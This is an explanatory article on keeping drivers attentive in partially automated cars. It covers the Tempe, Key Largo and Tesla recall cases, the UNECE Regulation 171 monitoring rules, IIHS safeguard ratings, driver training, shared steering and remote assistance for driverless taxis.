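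Critics worry about a pattern that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human nearest to a highly automated system can take the blame for a failure, even with little control over what happened, and that this protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France 447, where public criticism centred on the pilots.

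The Tempe crash fits Elish's description well. The operator was inattentive, but Uber had disabled the emergency braking, given her no alert and removed the second operator, and only she was charged. The Philadelphia crash fits less well, since driving drunk at 72 mph through roadworks is a crime whether or not the car is automated. If further investigation confirms that the Katy driver floored the accelerator deliberately, he had as much control as any driver. Elish's argument is about people who are blamed for more than they could control, so it does not excuse every driver who uses automation.

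In 2025, a civil jury divided the blame for a crash in Key Largo, Florida. In April 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot had run through a junction there and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. He accepted that he was at fault, but said he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held the driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensation at about $129 million, making Tesla's share nearly $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million as punishment. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

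The Florida verdict alone does not settle the law. Tesla had won two jury trials over Autopilot in California in 2023, and in 2024 it settled with the Mountain View driver's family just before their trial was due to begin. But the Florida case matters for Katy because the Florida driver also had his foot on the accelerator. Tesla argued that this had overridden the car's cruise control and made him solely responsible, but the jury assigned a third of the blame to the company.

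## What can keep a supervising driver attentive, or make one unnecessary?

Monitoring catches drivers who look away or let go of the wheel, but it cannot detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about it. Training improves drivers' knowledge more reliably than their behavior. A car can be designed to keep its driver steering, but then the driver gets less of the rest that buyers want. Waymo removed the supervising driver, though its cars still request help from people working remotely.

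### What a wheel sensor and a camera measure

A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to judge whether the driver is attentive, and issues warnings when the driver isn't. Older systems use sensors in the steering wheel that detect either the small turning force a hand applies or the hand's touch. A force sensor can miss a driver who is holding the wheel lightly on a straight road, which is one reason attentive drivers get warnings. Neither kind of sensor detects where the driver is looking.

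A cabin camera tracks where the driver's head and eyes point, usually with infrared light so that it works at night. This is closer to what supervision requires, but it still measures only direction. In the Philadelphia crash, the driver seems to have held a phone in front of her, and the camera system classified her as watching the road.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), an international rule for systems that a driver must supervise, acknowledges that monitoring cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement", or a wandering mind. Most of the Volvo employees who hit an obstacle on the test track would have passed both the eye and hand checks, because they were looking ahead and many had their hands on the wheel. Some drivers also deliberately defeat the checks.

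### From the first warning to a controlled stop

Regulation 171 took effect in September 2024 in the countries that apply it, which do not include the United States. According to the regulation, drivers supervise a system less as it gets better, so the system must monitor the driver's hands and eyes, and may not switch on unless it can monitor both.

The table shows the latest times the original text allows when a driver going faster than 10 km/h looks away from the road. The distances are for a car travelling at 120 km/h.

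| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do by then | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Tell the driver to look at the road | 167 m |
| 8 s | Make the warning stronger, with sound or vibration | 267 m |
| 13 s | Tell the driver to take over the steering at once | 433 m |
| 18 s | Begin bringing the car to a safe stop | 600 m |

The limits for taking hands off the wheel are looser. The first request comes after five seconds, or after ten if the driver is watching the road, and the car may begin its stop up to 20 seconds later. On a motorway, a car that can propose lane changes must also be able to move towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder where that is safe. A driver who causes more than one of these stops can't use the system again until the car is restarted.

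Even a car that meets these limits will often warn too late to prevent a given crash. At Mountain View, the Tesla began to steer wrongly about seven seconds before impact. A driver who looked away at that moment would get the first warning with two seconds left. Monitoring helps mainly by making long glances away rarer, so fewer drivers are looking elsewhere when something goes wrong.

Short glances are harder to deal with. The UNECE regulation allows a system to count a driver as attentive again after they look at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds, if that is long enough for the situation. A glance of that length was enough to reset the timer in the Ford that crashed in San Antonio. The regulation does require carmakers to deal with drivers who keep looking away briefly, for example by making them look at the road for longer, but carmakers can choose the method.

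The original text also left blank the places for rules on hands-free driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a 02 series of amendments* (2026) describes an April draft that covers periods when the system does not prompt the driver to hold the wheel. The draft would also strengthen driver monitoring, which makes sense because a hands-free car depends more on its camera.

Since July 2026, separate European Union rules have required every new car sold there to warn distracted drivers, whether or not the car can steer itself. Above 50 km/h, the warning must come once the driver has looked down for about three and a half seconds. A driver steering by hand may therefore get a warning sooner than Regulation 171 alone would require for someone supervising a car that steers itself.

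### How the safeguards did in tests

IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports tests of 14 systems from nine makers. None was rated good, one was rated acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor.

The engineers covered the camera, hid the driver's face, had the driver look down, and had the driver let go of the wheel. In hands-free cars, the driver also held a foam block about the size of a phone. A system was supposed to stay off in these conditions, or issue an alert if it was already on. No system passed every test, and the Mercedes had no driver-monitoring camera.

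To earn full marks for reminders, a car had to give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a message, within ten seconds of the driver's attention lapsing. Within 20 seconds it had to add a third kind or start slowing down. Lexus's Teammate system began its alerts after four seconds and slowed the car after 16. Seven systems failed to give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds, the time a car at 120 km/h takes to cover half a kilometre.

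Three systems never took emergency action, however long the driver ignored them. Others switched off silently when the driver unfastened the seat belt or when another safety feature was off, which can cause mode confusion.

IIHS also publishes grades for each part of the test. These are some of them:

| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures | Safety features |
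|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable | Good |
| GM Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Good | Good |
| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Marginal | Poor |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable | Poor |

David Harkey, the institute's president, was reassured that at least one system did well in each category, since this meant the remedies already existed. His assessment is a little generous for driver monitoring, where no system scored above "acceptable".

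Ford received the best grade for monitoring, including for BlueCruise in the Mustang Mach-E, the same system and model that crashed in San Antonio and Philadelphia. The tests used obvious lapses, such as a driver looking down continuously, whereas the San Antonio driver kept glancing up from the navigation screen. The foam-block test was closer to the Philadelphia crash, and Ford's system failed it because it did not detect that the driver's hands were full. A good grade therefore means that a car responds to some clear signs of inattention, but it does not measure how many inattentive drivers the car will miss.

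The published grades cover cars from the 2021 to 2024 model years, so they are a poor guide to the cars on sale in late 2026. Tesla, for example, has changed its software many times since.

Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, has graded assisted driving separately since 2020. It scores how much help the car gives and how well it keeps the driver engaged, and caps the credit for help at the engagement score. In the first round, a Tesla Model 3 scored very well for help but poorly for engagement, and received a grade of "moderate". This rule suits partial automation well because a maker can't earn a better grade by adding capability alone.

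### Did the 2023 Tesla recall work?

According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), the software update that Tesla issued in its December 2023 recall made five changes to Autopilot:

- It added an optional setting that lets the driver switch on Autopilot with one pull of the stalk. With this setting, an accidental turn of the wheel switches off the speed control as well as the steering, so the car slows and the driver is more likely to notice.
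- It made attention checks stricter near traffic lights and signs away from highways.
- It increased monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on.
- It suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly failed to respond.
- It made the warning text larger, and moved it higher on the screen in two models.

The first change was meant to prevent the accidental switch-offs that NHTSA had found in 111 crashes. But Tesla left the setting off by default in cars already on the road. Drivers had to turn it on themselves in a menu, and could turn it off again, even while driving.

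By late April 2024, NHTSA had counted 20 crashes in cars with the update. In nine the car hit something in its path, in six it lost grip, and five crashes followed an accidental steering override. The agency opened a new inquiry, described in its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). Its engineers had also tested the cars with the cabin camera obscured and found no difference in when warnings began under the old and new software.

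With 2 million cars on the road, some would crash even if the update had worked well, so the 20 crashes do not prove that it failed. To judge the update, one would need to compare crashes per mile driven on Autopilot with and without it. NHTSA asked Tesla for that mileage by week, and for the number of warnings. The engineers' test is more direct evidence of a weakness, although it covered only one condition.

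NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8 per cent, as having received the update. That is an excellent rate for a recall, but it does not show whether drivers changed their behaviour.

### Sleeping drivers

In September 2026, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, asked the US transport secretary to act on drivers who sleep in moving Teslas. He cited an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos that appeared to show this, 17 of them posted in 2026, according to his office's press release, *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026).

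The videos of sleeping drivers cannot show how common this is, and some could be staged. But a working monitoring system should detect closed eyes within seconds and then begin stopping the car, so even one genuine video of a long sleep at motorway speed would point to a gap in the safeguards.

Krishnamoorthi also objected to messages that Tesla reportedly showed to tired drivers. One read, "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD" (Full Self-Driving). A year earlier, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, had written to Tesla that this feature could encourage drivers to rely too much on the system and recommend it to people who might be unable to supervise it. She also quoted Tesla's public statement that a coming update would "reduce the need for driver attention".

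Tesla's idea has some merit, because a car that steers itself may keep a drowsy driver from drifting off the road before the next exit. But a drowsy driver is also the least likely to catch the system's mistakes, and the help may persuade them to keep driving instead of stopping. A message telling the driver to take a break would avoid that risk.

In the letter, Krishnamoorthi asked NHTSA whether it had tested Tesla's monitoring when the camera's view was impaired, and what findings would lead it to call the monitoring defective. He requested answers by 30 September. Tesla, the transport department and NHTSA did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

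### What training changes

Training can correct a driver's false beliefs about the car, which a camera monitoring the driver cannot detect. Safe Home Alabama's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems*, which summarises a study of how to train drivers, reports that formal instruction improves their understanding of these systems. Most drivers neither seek nor receive such instruction and learn mainly by trial and error.

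Drivers who understand the system better do not always drive more safely. In the Volvo experiment, about a quarter of the drivers still hit the rubbish bag after a half-hour lesson that covered this exact danger.

Drivers can forget what they were taught about a system if their later driving doesn't reinforce it. In a 2015 study, Matthias Beggiato and colleagues followed 15 drivers as they used adaptive cruise control on ten drives over about two months. The drivers read about the system's limits at the start, but tended to forget the ones they did not then encounter on the road. This is a problem for partial automation, because drivers rarely see the failures they most need to remember.

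Experiments published in 2016 and 2018 found that even simple introductory information had lasting effects on how people viewed and used automation. A short lesson at the dealership might therefore help, but a salesperson who tells a buyer the car "basically drives itself" may do lasting harm.

Regulation 171 requires carmakers to provide free information about a system's limits in non-technical language. But UNECE admits that neither the regulation nor the approval authorities can guarantee that drivers will read or understand this information. Occasional reminders in the car might work better than one lesson, since they could cover the rare failures that drivers don't learn about from experience. To find out, researchers would have to test drivers months later and record whether they brake for a hazard, as well as whether they can describe it.

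### Keeping the driver at work

Designers can also leave drivers enough to do that their attention is less likely to drift. Young and Stanton want carmakers to use sensors to help people see and judge, but leave control of the car to the driver. For example, a car could help its driver see the poorly marked edge of a rural road at night. They also suggest asking whether the problem needs advanced technology. If drivers misjudge how fast they are closing on the car ahead, better brake lights might help as much as automatic speed control. Young and Stanton concede that drivers may offset the benefit of better vision by changing how they drive.

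Shared steering, in which the car adds a guiding force to the wheel, also keeps the driver's hands busy. Sebastiaan Petermeijer and colleagues tested this with 32 people in a driving simulator in 2015. Some versions guided the wheel all the time, and others only when the car had strayed half a metre from the middle of the lane. Towards the end of each drive, the researchers switched the guidance off without warning.

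All the versions prevented large errors. Continuous guidance kept the car closest to the middle, but drivers steered worse for a short time after it disappeared. This didn't happen with the versions that acted only when needed. Drivers can therefore come to rely even on shared control, though briefly steering worse is a much smaller problem than no longer watching the road.

Many cars on sale already allow a mild form of shared steering, in which lane centring stays on while the driver makes small corrections. In the IIHS tests, 11 of the 14 systems did this. GM's Super Cruise and both Tesla systems switched lane centring off when the driver steered at all. Drivers learn from this to leave the wheel alone, and some Tesla owners have complained of switching the system off by accident. Regulation 171 limits the force needed to override the steering to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five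 kilograms, and lets a system stay on while the driver steers round a pothole.

IIHS argues that keeping drivers physically involved can help keep them mentally engaged. This is plausible for drivers who are actually steering, but it does not seem to hold for those who only keep a hand on the wheel, because Volvo's reminders to do so did not visibly reduce crashes. The more a driver has to steer, the less useful the car is to someone who bought it to make long trips less tiring.

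### Avoiding the middle

Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo in 2016, planned a motorway system that a driver would supervise. In 2012 it lent cars to employees from outside the project, told them to watch the road all the time, and filmed them. The employees came to trust the cars very quickly. One turned round to search the back seat at 65 mph, and another fell asleep. The company abandoned the system and set out to build cars that need no driver.

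Google published no figures from this trial, so we can't tell from it how often people stopped watching. But the participants had agreed to supervise the car and knew that cameras were recording them, so they had more reason to be careful than ordinary owners do.

Young and Stanton turn the same idea into a general rule, which they call the "cliff-edge" principle. They argue that the person should keep their full role until the machine can do the whole task, then give it up all at once, rather than lose it step by step as the technology improves. They make an exception for jobs that people do without conscious thought or cannot do fast enough, such as keeping a skidding car stable. They think problems start when a machine takes over part of a task that needs a person's attention.

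The principle is to avoid systems that need a supervisor and to wait until full automation has "perfect reliability". The second demand is too strict. Waymo's cars make mistakes, yet they have had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers in the same cities. Waiting for perfection would have meant giving up that benefit. Young and Stanton expected full automation of driving to be several decades away, but driverless taxis already do the whole task within limited areas. A better rule would be to remove the supervisor once the unsupervised car is clearly safer than a human driver on the same roads.

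The main objection is that imperfect automation could save lives now. Young and Stanton cite a model in which vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. They see some merit in this, but doubt that such figures account for how drivers behave. The objection is a strong argument against waiting for perfect driverless cars, but a much weaker one for cars that a driver must supervise, because the best insurance studies found no fall in crashes among cars with partial automation.

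The best argument for partial systems is that they can improve with use. Each time a driver corrects the car, engineers may learn about a situation it cannot handle, and a software update can then improve every car at once. Private owners cover far more miles than any team of test drivers could. But drivers may watch the system less as it improves, which can cancel the gain.

Waymo could not entirely skip human supervision either, and it paid specialists to supervise its cars during development. An employer can select its supervisors, train them, limit their hours and put two in a car. It can also manage them badly, as Uber did before the crash in Tempe. The cliff-edge principle spares customers the job of supervising, but developers still need people to do it.

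### The people who help driverless taxis

When a driverless taxi requests help, a remote assistant looks through its cameras and answers a question or suggests a path. Because the car alerts them, assistants avoid the worst part of supervision, which is watching a car that is driving well. The car can usually slow down or stop while it waits.

Other parts of the problem remain when the job moves to a remote assistant. An assistant who answers a call hasn't seen the last few minutes and has to work out the scene from a screen, much like a driver looking up from a phone. If the car proposes a path and is nearly always right, the assistant may start approving its suggestions without checking them properly. A remote driver, who steers or brakes from a distance, has an even harder job because of delays in the video and controls. At 50 km/h, a delay of half a second adds seven metres to the distance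 the car travels before it responds.

The arrangement also depends on the car detecting that it needs help. A car that misreads the road, as Waymo's cars did when they entered closed construction zones, may not call for help. An attentive driver on board might have seen the cones that an assistant waiting for a call would miss.

Calls can also arrive all at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that each car in a fleet of 1,000 needs one minute of help every two hours. On average, between eight and nine assistants are busy. Then a power failure puts out the traffic lights in part of the city, and 300 cars need help within five minutes. At one minute each, handling all the calls in that time would take 60 assistants.

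Waymo said that during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights, but some requested confirmation from a person about what to do. The requests came faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. An operator can hire enough people for the worst hour, who will have little to do the rest of the time, or it can program its cars to send fewer requests. Waymo chose to change its software to give its cars information about power cuts, so that they would cross such junctions more decisively.
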